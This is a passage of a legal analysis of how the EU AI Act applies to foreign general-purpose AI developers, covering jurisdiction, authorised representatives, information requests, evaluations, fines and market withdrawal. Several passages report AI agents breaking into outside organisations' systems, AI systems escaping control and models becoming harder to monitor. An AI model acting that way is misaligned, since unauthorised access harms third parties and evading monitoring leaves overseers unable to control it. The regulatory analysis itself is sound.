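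The CJEU rejected both arguments. It accepted the effects test because that test has the same purpose as an older one, which asks whether a company put an anticompetitive agreement into practice in Europe. Both are meant to prevent companies from escaping EU law by acting elsewhere. Probable effects are enough to meet the test's foreseeability requirement. The Lenovo agreements were part of a wider strategy to keep AMD out of the most important sales channels, and the court assessed that strategy as a whole because judging each agreement separately would have let parts of it escape EU law. Wolters Kluwer's *Major victory for Intel as CJEU sends case back to General Court* notes that the judges rejected their Advocate General's advice to take a narrower view of jurisdiction. Intel won on another ground, and the case went back to the lower court.

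These judgments support the AI Act's reach, with two qualifications. First, they come from the EU's own courts, and under *Lotus* no state can decide the limits of its jurisdiction alone. Kamminga notes that states disagree on the exact content of the effects doctrine, although the United States has used it more than anyone else and could hardly object to it in principle. Second, both cases concerned prohibitions on harming competition in Europe, whereas the AI Act requires companies to take steps in advance against harms that may never occur.

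### Restraint in Google v CNIL

The EU courts have been more cautious about orders that change what people outside Europe can see. The case usually cited is the CJEU's *Google v CNIL* (2019). Under EU data protection law, people can sometimes require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them only from its European versions and later offered to block them for users in the person's own country. The CNIL fined it €100,000.

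The CJEU held that EU law did not oblige Google to remove the links worldwide. The court said the EU legislature had the power to impose such a duty, because a search abroad can have "immediate and substantial effects" on a person in the Union. But many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, or balance it differently against freedom of information, and nothing in the legislation showed that lawmakers had chosen to extend the right beyond the Union. EU law also had no procedure for authorities to weigh the interests of people outside Europe.

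Google still had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all member states and, where necessary, take measures that at least "seriously discourage" users in the Union from reaching them another way. The court added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal, so a national authority may order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Kamminga's summary that the right to be forgotten had "no extraterritorial application" is therefore a little too simple.

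For AI, the judgment suggests that a duty covers conduct outside Europe only as far as the legislation shows lawmakers intended. If the AI Office wanted a developer to block certain answers, the developer could argue that blocking them for European users was enough. That argument is much weaker for training and security, because Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, and a developer cannot protect a model by securing its European copy while an identical copy in Texas is open to theft.

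### The case for the AI Act's reach

No international court has ruled on the systemic-risk rules. The argument that they are lawful has four premises:

1. A state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection to that conduct.
2. Supplying a model to customers in the EU creates a connection, wherever the developer trained it.
3. The connection extends to the duties in Article 55, because training, testing and security abroad affect how dangerous the model is to people in the EU.
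4. The EU enforces the duties only on its own territory, and no other state requires developers to breach them.

The general rule about connections is well established. The premise about supply is also strong for a model on open sale, because the court in *Gencor* gave weight to sales. It is weaker if a product maker brought the model to Europe without the developer's involvement, although the developer can avoid that by clearly excluding the EU.

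Whether EU rules conflict with other states' policies depends on politics as well as law. Under *Gencor*, an American preference for lighter regulation does not create a conflict, because a developer can satisfy both governments by testing more than American law requires. A conflict would arise if the United States or China prohibited a developer from giving the AI Office the information it must supply. On Ryngaert's broader view of interference, some conflict already exists, because a decision not to regulate developers is also a policy.

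Most of the disagreement is about whether one sale can justify duties that cover so much of a developer's work.

### Can one sale regulate a whole company?

Ryngaert objects that conditions on market access can amount to worldwide legislation. Airlines, for example, can hardly avoid European airports, so European rules about a flight can govern the part of it outside Europe. The strictest law then displaces the laws of other states, even states with a closer connection to the conduct.

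The objection applies with some force to AI, because a developer usually trains one large model for all its markets. If it must assess risks during training because it plans to sell in Europe, Americans also get a model developed under European rules. Security requirements have the same effect, since one set of weights normally has one set of protections.

This objection has good replies. A factory that makes one version of a product for every market also follows the strictest standard everywhere, usually because that costs less. A developer that stays out of Europe has no duties under Chapter V, and some developers have released models elsewhere first. International law allows several states to regulate the same conduct. The duties also concern systemic risks in the Union, so the Act does not require a developer to protect Americans for their own sake, even if they benefit.

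These replies are more convincing when a duty covers only the model on sale than when it extends to the developer's other work. Because the Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, selling a modest version in Paris could create duties for a more capable one that only American staff use. The Commission might cite *Intel* and argue that it should look at the developer's conduct as a whole. But Intel's agreements formed a strategy to keep a rival's products off the market, including in Europe, whereas an internal research version may have nothing to do with Europe. The EU would probably need to show that the unreleased version itself posed a risk there, for example because thieves could steal it and use it against European targets. A duty covering every model a company owns, including unrelated ones it has never offered in Europe, would be much harder to defend.

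### Few users, severe effects

Suppose a developer in Texas sells thirty companies in the EU access to a specialised but very capable model that could help a skilled criminal shut down a power grid. Those sales are enough to place the model on the market under the Act. Under international law, however, so few sales only weakly justify supervising the developer's training and security, so a regulator would have to rely more on the model's possible effects.

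*Gencor* and *Intel* give only partial guidance, because the courts measured effects by market share and commercial strategy, and neither case involved a small chance of a disaster. An attack on a power grid would have a substantial effect if it happened. If the chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year and the damage would be €100 billion, the expected loss is €100 million a year, which a regulator could reasonably call substantial. It is less clear that the attack is foreseeable under *Intel*, which referred to probable effects, because an attack is very unlikely in any given year.

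Immediacy is also hard to show, because the harm depends on what a criminal decides to do. *Gencor* helps the EU, since the court accepted that creating the conditions for later abuse was an immediate effect. But the likely abusers in that case were the dominant suppliers themselves, while a model's developer may have no connection to the attacker.

The EU could also invoke the protective principle, which covers foreign threats to a state's essential interests. States have used it mainly for crimes such as counterfeiting and espionage, and Kamminga calls it a rather uncertain basis because its conditions are poorly defined. Selling a product for lawful use is far from the typical case.

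The EU's claim over the Texas developer is probably still sound, because the developer chose to supply customers in Europe and the possible harm is severe enough to give the EU an interest in how the developer trains and protects the model. If the developer had no European customers, the EU would have to rely on effects or the protective principle alone. A new law on that basis might be defensible for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the current Act does not cover that case.

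## The authorised representative, information requests and evaluations

To enforce its rules, the EU must find out what developers do in California or Hangzhou, where its officials have no inspection powers. The Act therefore requires most foreign developers to appoint someone in Europe to deal with the AI Office. It also lets the Commission demand documents, explanations and access to the model.

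### What Article 54 requires

A provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative can be a person or a company but must be established in the Union and hold a written mandate. Under Article 54, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reproduces on its website, the mandate must empower the representative to:

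- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its duties under Article 53 and, for systemic-risk models, Article 55;
- keep a copy of the documentation, with the provider's contact details, available to the authorities for ten years after the model's release;
- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information needed to show compliance;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action on the model, including after other companies have built it into their products.

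The AI Office may contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. The provider must enable the representative to carry out its tasks, which in practice means sharing internal documents.

Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024) says an appointment letter is enough to create the mandate, but recommends a separate contract covering confidentiality, access to documents and liability. The law firm expects some providers to appoint a European subsidiary and others to hire a professional firm.

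It is unclear how thorough the representative's checks must be. Anyone can confirm that a document exists, but judging whether a developer has adequately reduced the risk of cyberattacks takes people who can test models. A small compliance firm will probably have to rely on what the developer tells it.

If the representative "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. A representative therefore cannot excuse itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. Read literally, the rule covers even minor breaches, so a late incident report could require the representative to end the mandate.

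This duty could alert the AI Office to problems it would otherwise miss, but representatives have incentives not to carry it out. A professional firm would lose a client by resigning, and a subsidiary would have to report its own parent company. A resignation would also leave the AI Office without a local contact just when it had reason to investigate. Article 54 sets no deadline for appointing a successor and does not specify who keeps the ten-year file in the meantime.

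### Open-weight models from China

Developers of open-source models need a representative only if the model has systemic risk. The exemption probably excludes these models because a regulator can learn little from published weights about how the developer assessed the model's risks, what its tests found or how it handles incidents. Open release is also irreversible, so the AI Office has more reason to want a contact and documentation beforehand.

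Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and whether they need a representative can depend on a compute estimate. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, releases its weights under the permissive MIT licence. According to netzstrategen's company profile, *DeepSeek*, its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion at a time. Training compute is estimated from the smaller number. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, V4-Pro would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion training tokens. With 32 trillion, it would be 6% below the threshold, well within the 30% error that the Commission's guidelines accept.

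Even if the result were below the threshold, the Commission could still designate the model for its capabilities. The developer would then need a representative for a model already on the market, and Article 54 sets no timetable for that situation. A Chinese developer may also face limits at home on what it can disclose to a foreign authority.

### Who has appointed a representative

There appears to be no public register of representatives for general-purpose models, and Article 54 does not require providers to publish the representative's name. The Commission's template for the public summary of training content does have a field for it. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) left the template's instruction in that field when it published the summary for its Apertus model, presumably because Apertus is an open model and exempt from Article 54.

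OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names OpenAI Ireland Ltd, in Dublin, as the provider and marks the field for a representative as not applicable. OpenAI can argue that the Irish company counts as the provider because an American laboratory developed the model for it and it markets the model under its own name.

This arrangement makes a company in the EU responsible for all the provider's duties. It also means OpenAI has no representative with a separate duty to check its compliance and resign over breaches. The engineers, servers and most of the records presumably remain in the United States, so the Irish company depends on its parent to answer technical questions.

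Anthropic may have a similar arrangement. It states in a report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, that Anthropic Ireland provides Claude.ai in the Union. That does not establish which company is the model's provider under the AI Act, or whether that company needs a representative.

Some other foreign developers have appointed an authorised representative, because Mätzler's firm, Prighter, acts as one for providers of general-purpose models. It is mostly unknown which American or Chinese companies have done so.

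The training summaries give a rough idea of which Chinese companies are engaging with Chapter V at all. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from a research group in Dublin, lists 80 summaries, including ones from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax, but none from Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. A company that publishes a summary probably accepts that the rules apply to it, but it may still have no authorised representative. DeepSeek, for instance, would not need one if V4 is exempt.

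### Is the representative liable?

The main benefit of a representative is that the AI Office can send a request to an address in the Union and expect to find the documentation there, even if the developer has no European office. But the representative holds only the paperwork, and usually controls neither the model nor the people who trained it.

It is also doubtful that the Commission could fine a representative for neglecting its duties. Article 101 sets out the fines for general-purpose models, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page mentions only providers. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, says that representatives can be fined, citing Article 99(4)(b), but that provision covers breaches of Article 22, which concerns representatives for high-risk AI systems. National authorities can penalise "operators", a term that includes representatives,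 but the Commission has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, led to a similar debate. Its Article 27 requires many foreign companies that serve or monitor people in the Union to appoint a representative there. According to recital 80, the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company breaks the rules. Some lawyers took this to mean the representative was liable for the company's breaches.

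The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, rejected that reading in its 2019 guidelines. Regulators may address a fine against the foreign company to its representative, but the representative is directly liable only for its own duties, such as keeping certain records and answering regulators' questions. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the High Court in London likewise struck out a claim against a British company that represented an American data business.

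The AI Act gives representatives of model providers more duties than GDPR representatives have, since they must verify compliance and resign over breaches. But it has no equivalent of the GDPR's recital 80, so the case for making them pay for a developer's breach is even weaker. The EU therefore cannot count on collecting a fine from the representative if a foreign developer refuses to pay. Representatives could still be liable to their clients under contract, which is why Stephenson Harwood recommends liability caps and indemnities.

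### The power to request information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55. It can also ask for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs information for its work.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must reply. Lawyers can answer for a client, but the client remains responsible for the answers.

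The Commission's power to request information is broad enough to help it determine whether the Act covers a model that a company keeps in-house. That can depend on the model's training history and on who uses it, which usually only the developer knows. If the company has other models on the EU market, the Commission could argue that it needs this information to assess whether the company is complying. That argument would not work against a company with no model on that market.

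The European Commission normally starts with informal exchanges with providers about their safety practices, rather than a formal request. It calls these exchanges "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as its first tool of choice. It has held them since 2025 and planned to intensify them after gaining its enforcement powers in August 2026. The dialogues are quicker than formal proceedings and may produce franker answers, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the Commission asked or what a company promised.

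### The requests of 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission can then adopt a decision requiring an answer. Article 91 does not distinguish between the two kinds of request, but the AI Office seems to follow a similar practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies risk a fine for not answering only after a second request.

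There were two sets of questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. They covered:

- cybersecurity and physical security, particularly how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access outside evaluators get and what the company does with their recommendations;
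- how the company monitors the use of a model after release.

The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The Commission has not published the names of the companies that received the August requests, and accounts of them differ. A legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says the recipients came from different regions and included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Virkkunen said the AI Office had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German article that draws on the news agency Agence Europe, says the requests went mainly to companies outside those informal exchanges. It adds that the Commission had not said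 whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

No Chinese recipient appears to have been confirmed either, but it would be surprising if there were none. Several large Chinese developers have no summary in AIAL's list, and the copyright questions were aimed at such companies.

By October, the Commission was publicly seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a news agency report, linked this to cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the AI Office sent requests because the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient. The requests concerned the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The topics Virkkunen listed publicly closely match the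 August questions, so it is unclear whether these were new requests or part of the first round.

Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission may still be able to ask questions, since it needs the facts to decide whether the Act applies.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions are more specific than the August ones, and the companies' answers could be checked against accounts from the organisations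 their models attacked.

As far as is publicly known, the requests had not led to a formal evaluation or a fine by early December 2026. They have shown that the AI Office can question American developers about events that began on the developers' own servers. How fully the companies answered is not public.

### The power to evaluate a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can access the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

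An API lets testers send a model questions and read its answers. It may not show them the safeguards the developer has added around the model, how the model behaves without them, or what happens inside it as it works. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, therefore provides for much deeper access. The Commission can request access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can request every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

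The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity when necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions and adjust the model to pass them. In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the broad access powers as a meaningful clarification of the Act.

These powers fit within the limits of international law more easily than an inspection would. The provider opens a connection to its own model, and the Commission can fine it for refusing, but EU officials do not enter a data centre in Texas. The American or Chinese government could still object that the EU was compelling a company to hand over sensitive technology, especially if the request covered model weights. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Doing that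 in the United States without the government's agreement would be much harder to defend.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation, either directly from the scientific panel or through an open call. Providers can raise concerns about an expert but have no veto. When judging experts' independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it may shrink the pool considerably, because many people who know how to test the most advanced models have recently worked for the companies that build them.

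### How much the AI Office can check

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler notes that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Thirty-six people could study a few models closely but could not test every important release. AIAL's lists contain nine training summaries from Anthropic alone, some covering more than one model. If a thorough evaluation took six specialists three months, and half the unit worked only on evaluations, the unit could complete about 12 a year. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the AI Office will have to choose carefully which models to evaluate and rely on developers' own tests for the rest.

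In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society and other civil-society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, and to follow information requests with evaluations where necessary.

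Other EU bodies can do some of the testing. KIberblick reports that by September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The access does not appear to have come from a formal decision under Article 92, so it probably depended on the companies' cooperation. The EU could learn a good deal from such testing about what the models can do in a cyberattack, but less about whether a developer protects its weights or reports incidents on time. The AI Office would still have to establish that from the company's records.

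## Fines and removal from the EU market

If the AI Office concludes that a developer has broken the rules, the Commission can order changes to the model or its removal under Article 93 and fine the developer under Article 101. The Commission has had both powers since 2 August 2026. But a fine does little if the Commission cannot collect it, and a removal order works only if the developer still controls the model.

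### Orders to change or remove a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level;
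- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Under the Act, these are requests, but they work as orders because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model.

The first measure does not mention Article 55, which contains the special duties for systemic-risk models. If a developer protects its weights badly, the Commission can fine the developer, or evaluate the model and then ask for mitigation. It can also restrict the model, because the third measure has no precondition of its own. Read literally, the Act makes it easier to remove a model over a breach of Article 55 than to order compliance with that article. A court would probably still expect the Commission to try a milder measure first. The recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page supports a broader reading, because it describes all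 these measures as ways to enforce providers' obligations generally.

It is also not entirely clear what "withdraw" and "recall" mean for models, because the Act defines both terms only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The same meanings presumably apply to models.

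Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments during the dialogue, such as limiting a model's hacking abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. The Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter. This spares the provider a formal finding that it broke the law and is much quicker for the Commission than litigation.

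Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has infringed the Act. The regulation sets no maximum duration for such a ban.

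A developer could argue that the Commission exceeded its authority by providing for emergency bans. The Act authorised it to write rules on evaluations and on procedural safeguards in fine cases, and these bans do not clearly fall under either. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation merely provides for urgent cases. No court has considered the question.

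### The size of a fine

Article 101 covers four kinds of infringement, provided that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a provider that:

- breaches the Act's relevant provisions, including the systemic-risk duties;
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
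- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

A company can face a fine for obstructing an investigation even if its model complies. It also cannot easily defend itself by saying it misunderstood the law. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has held that a company may be fined even if its lawyers told it that its conduct was legal.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If that turnover is below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3% of it.

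| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

The maximum fine equals about 11 days of sales for the largest company in the table and could bankrupt the smallest. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice.

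The maximum fine for a fast-growing company depends on which year's turnover is used. If a developer's turnover rises from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the maximum rises from €300 million to €900 million. In competition law, the relevant year is normally the one before the Commission's decision. If the same rule applies here, a long investigation would raise the maximum for a developer whose turnover is still growing.

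The Act is less clear about whose turnover counts. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of GPT-6 Astra. If a subsidiary in that position had a turnover of €5 billion and its group had €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €150 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and €1.5 billion based on the group's. The Act's general article on penalties refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can cover a whole corporate group, but Article 101 refers only to providers. The Court of Justice would probably prefer the group figure, because fines must be dissuasive and a company could otherwise lower its maximum fine by choosing a small subsidiary as the provider. A developer could still argue from the wording of Article 101 that only the provider's own turnover counts.

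There is a similar gap for daily penalties, which regulators use to pressure a company until it complies. The text of Article 101 on the European Commission's page mentions a "periodic penalty payment" among the amounts to be fixed, but it sets no rate and does not expressly authorise such payments. Without them, a company that keeps ignoring an order faces further proceedings but not a penalty that grows each day.

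### The provider's rights and court review

The implementing regulation, which sets out the procedure for fines, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission had gained the power to impose fines eight days earlier.

A case formally begins when the Commission opens proceedings, although it can request information and evaluate models before then. If it still suspects an infringement after investigating, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and may ask for more time. The reply can be at most 50 pages, not counting evidence. The provider can also see the Commission's file, but normally only outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted documents, because they may contain other companies' secrets.

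The European Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts that period. If a breach ended in September 2027, the deadline would be September 2032, but an information request in March 2029 would move it to March 2034. Further requests could extend the deadline again, but the Commission must act within ten years of the end of the breach, in this case by September 2037, not counting time during which its decision is before the Court of Justice.

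Orders under Article 93 follow a different procedure. The Act gives providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which include a statement of reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond. The Commission can issue an order without hearing from the provider first if the matter is too urgent.

A provider can challenge fines and orders in the EU courts, starting with the General Court. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount, but they can only decide whether an order to withdraw a model was lawful. A challenge does not automatically suspend a fine or an order, so a provider that wanted to keep selling its model during the case would have to ask the court for interim relief.

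Disputes over Commission fines can last more than a decade. The Commission fined Intel in 2009, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. An AI developer would probably replace the model in question several times before a comparable case ended.

### No formal case by early December 2026

The Commission had not opened any proceedings under Article 101 by 6 December 2026, but it may be close to doing so. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said in October that the EU was investigating the two companies, but it was describing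 the stage before formal proceedings.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the summer's incidents, in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems, as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies can answer that the Act exempts research and testing. OpenAI may have a second defence, because it disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and the fines in Article 101 did not apply until August. OpenAI already had duties under the Act, but EU law generally forbids a penalty that was not available at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued into August, or a misleading answer to one of its requests.

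The AI Office is under political pressure to act. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for Chinese business readers, quotes Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively. A shortage of staff may limit what the office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the size of the evaluation unit in July 2026.

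### Collecting a fine abroad

Collecting a fine inside the EU is straightforward. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission decision that imposes a fine is enforceable in every member state. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic. The Commission can then use that country's ordinary debt-collection procedures, such as freezing a bank account.

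To collect a fine outside the EU, the Commission would need the help of a foreign court, and foreign courts generally refuse to collect another state's penalties. In 1825 the American chief justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". A court that collected a foreign fine would be helping another government exercise state power in the court's own country. It might also have to judge whether the policy behind the fine was acceptable, which most judges prefer to leave to diplomats.

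In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether a law's purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to compensate an injured person. A Commission fine is a punishment, and the money goes to the EU's budget. California and many other US states have also adopted a model law on foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines and penalties. Chinese courts can recognise foreign civil judgments under treaties or reciprocity, but a regulator's fine is not a civil judgment.

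Countries can agree to collect each other's fines, and EU members do so for many offences. No such agreement with the United States or China appears to cover fines under the AI Act.

Compensation is easier to collect than a fine. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a US appeals court held that a French award of €2 million was not a penalty, because it served to compensate a copyright holder. A European company that won damages from an American developer might therefore be able to collect them in California, even though the Commission could not collect a fine there. The company would have to sue under national law, because the AI Act gives injured companies no right to damages.

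### Clearview AI

European privacy regulators have already tried to fine Clearview AI, a New York company with no business in the EU. Clearview copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. The regulators found that it had broken the GDPR by collecting images of Europeans' faces without a legal basis. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it.

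| Regulator | Year | Fine | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | up to €5.1 million for not complying |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | |

The EU fines and the French penalty total €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, saying that regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. Clearview lost the right to appeal the Dutch fine because it did not formally object, but that does not help the Dutch regulator find assets. The regulator says it is investigating whether it can hold the company's directors personally liable, which could at least make travel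 to Europe risky for them.

Clearview contested the British fine, and a tribunal overturned it in 2023. The company's customers were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies, and the tribunal considered their activities outside the scope of the law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision, held that British privacy law covered Clearview, and sent the case back. This ruling, which appears to be the most recent major one on the fines, strengthens regulators' claim to authority over companies abroad but does not give them a way to collect the fines.

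Clearview has, by contrast, settled claims in American courts. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave people whose faces it had collected 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million.

Clearview is an imperfect comparison for AI developers. It came under the GDPR because it monitored people in Europe, which it could do without selling anything there. The AI Act's model rules apply only to developers that place a model on the EU market, so those developers usually have some European business to lose. The closest equivalent to Clearview is a Chinese laboratory that uploads open weights and has no European office, account or paying customer. The Act covers that laboratory, but the Commission probably could not collect a fine from it.

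### Companies with European business

Unlike Clearview, the largest American developers have subsidiaries, staff and bank accounts in the EU, and many European customers who pay them every month. If one of them refused to pay a fine, the Commission could ask a national court to seize money in those accounts or redirect customers' payments. Intel paid its fine in 2009 while appealing, and the Commission repaid the money after a court annulled the fine.

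Corporate structure can still make a fine harder to collect. If the Commission fined only an American parent, it could not automatically take money from the Irish subsidiary, because the two are separate legal persons. It could try to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, or address the decision to both companies, as it often does in competition cases. If it fined only the subsidiary, the parent might have left too little money there to pay the fine.

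The Commission may also be able to collect a fine from a developer with no EU subsidiary. Suppose a company in Texas sells API access to 200 European firms for €40 million a year and is fined €15 million. National courts could in principle order those customers to pay the Commission instead, and about four and a half months of sales would cover the fine. The developer could cut off its customers first, but it would lose €40 million a year to avoid a single €15 million fine. The Commission could also wait, since it has five years to collect after a fine becomes final and each attempt to enforce payment restarts that period.

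### Restricting a model sold through an API

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can carry out a restriction order quickly, because every request passes through its systems. It could close accounts with European billing addresses, reject requests from European internet addresses and remove the model from its European apps. It would also have to tell the cloud companies that resell the model to do the same.

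In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and controls. Some Italians got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

Business customers are harder to classify as inside or outside the EU market. An American bank might use the model in its Madrid branch through an account in New York, and an app maker in Seoul might pass requests from users in France to the model. The Commission's order would need to specify whether the developer must cut off such customers or only require them to block use in the EU. It would also need to list the versions it covers, since an order against "the model" could remove every version from the same pre-training run, including older ones that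 nobody considers dangerous.

The Commission can restrict access to a model without ending it entirely. It could ask the developer to switch off only the functions that let the model act on other computers, or to serve only customers it has vetted. It could also allow a transition period, which may be necessary if hospitals or banks have built the model into their software.

A restriction order protects Europeans only from risks that depend on the model's availability in Europe. A criminal outside Europe could still use the model against a European target. An order also would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the breach began in an internal test rather than with a customer.

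### Recalling open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it loses most of its control over them. It can delete the files from its own page, ask Hugging Face to remove them and close its own API to Europeans, but it cannot delete the copies that others have already downloaded or find out where they all are. It also cannot shut those copies down remotely, because the weights can run without contacting the developer.

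The model files are easy to keep because they fit on an ordinary hard drive. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Anyone who has a copy can upload it again under another name or train it further. Permissive licences such as MIT, which DeepSeek uses, let people redistribute the weights and contain no term allowing the developer to withdraw that permission.

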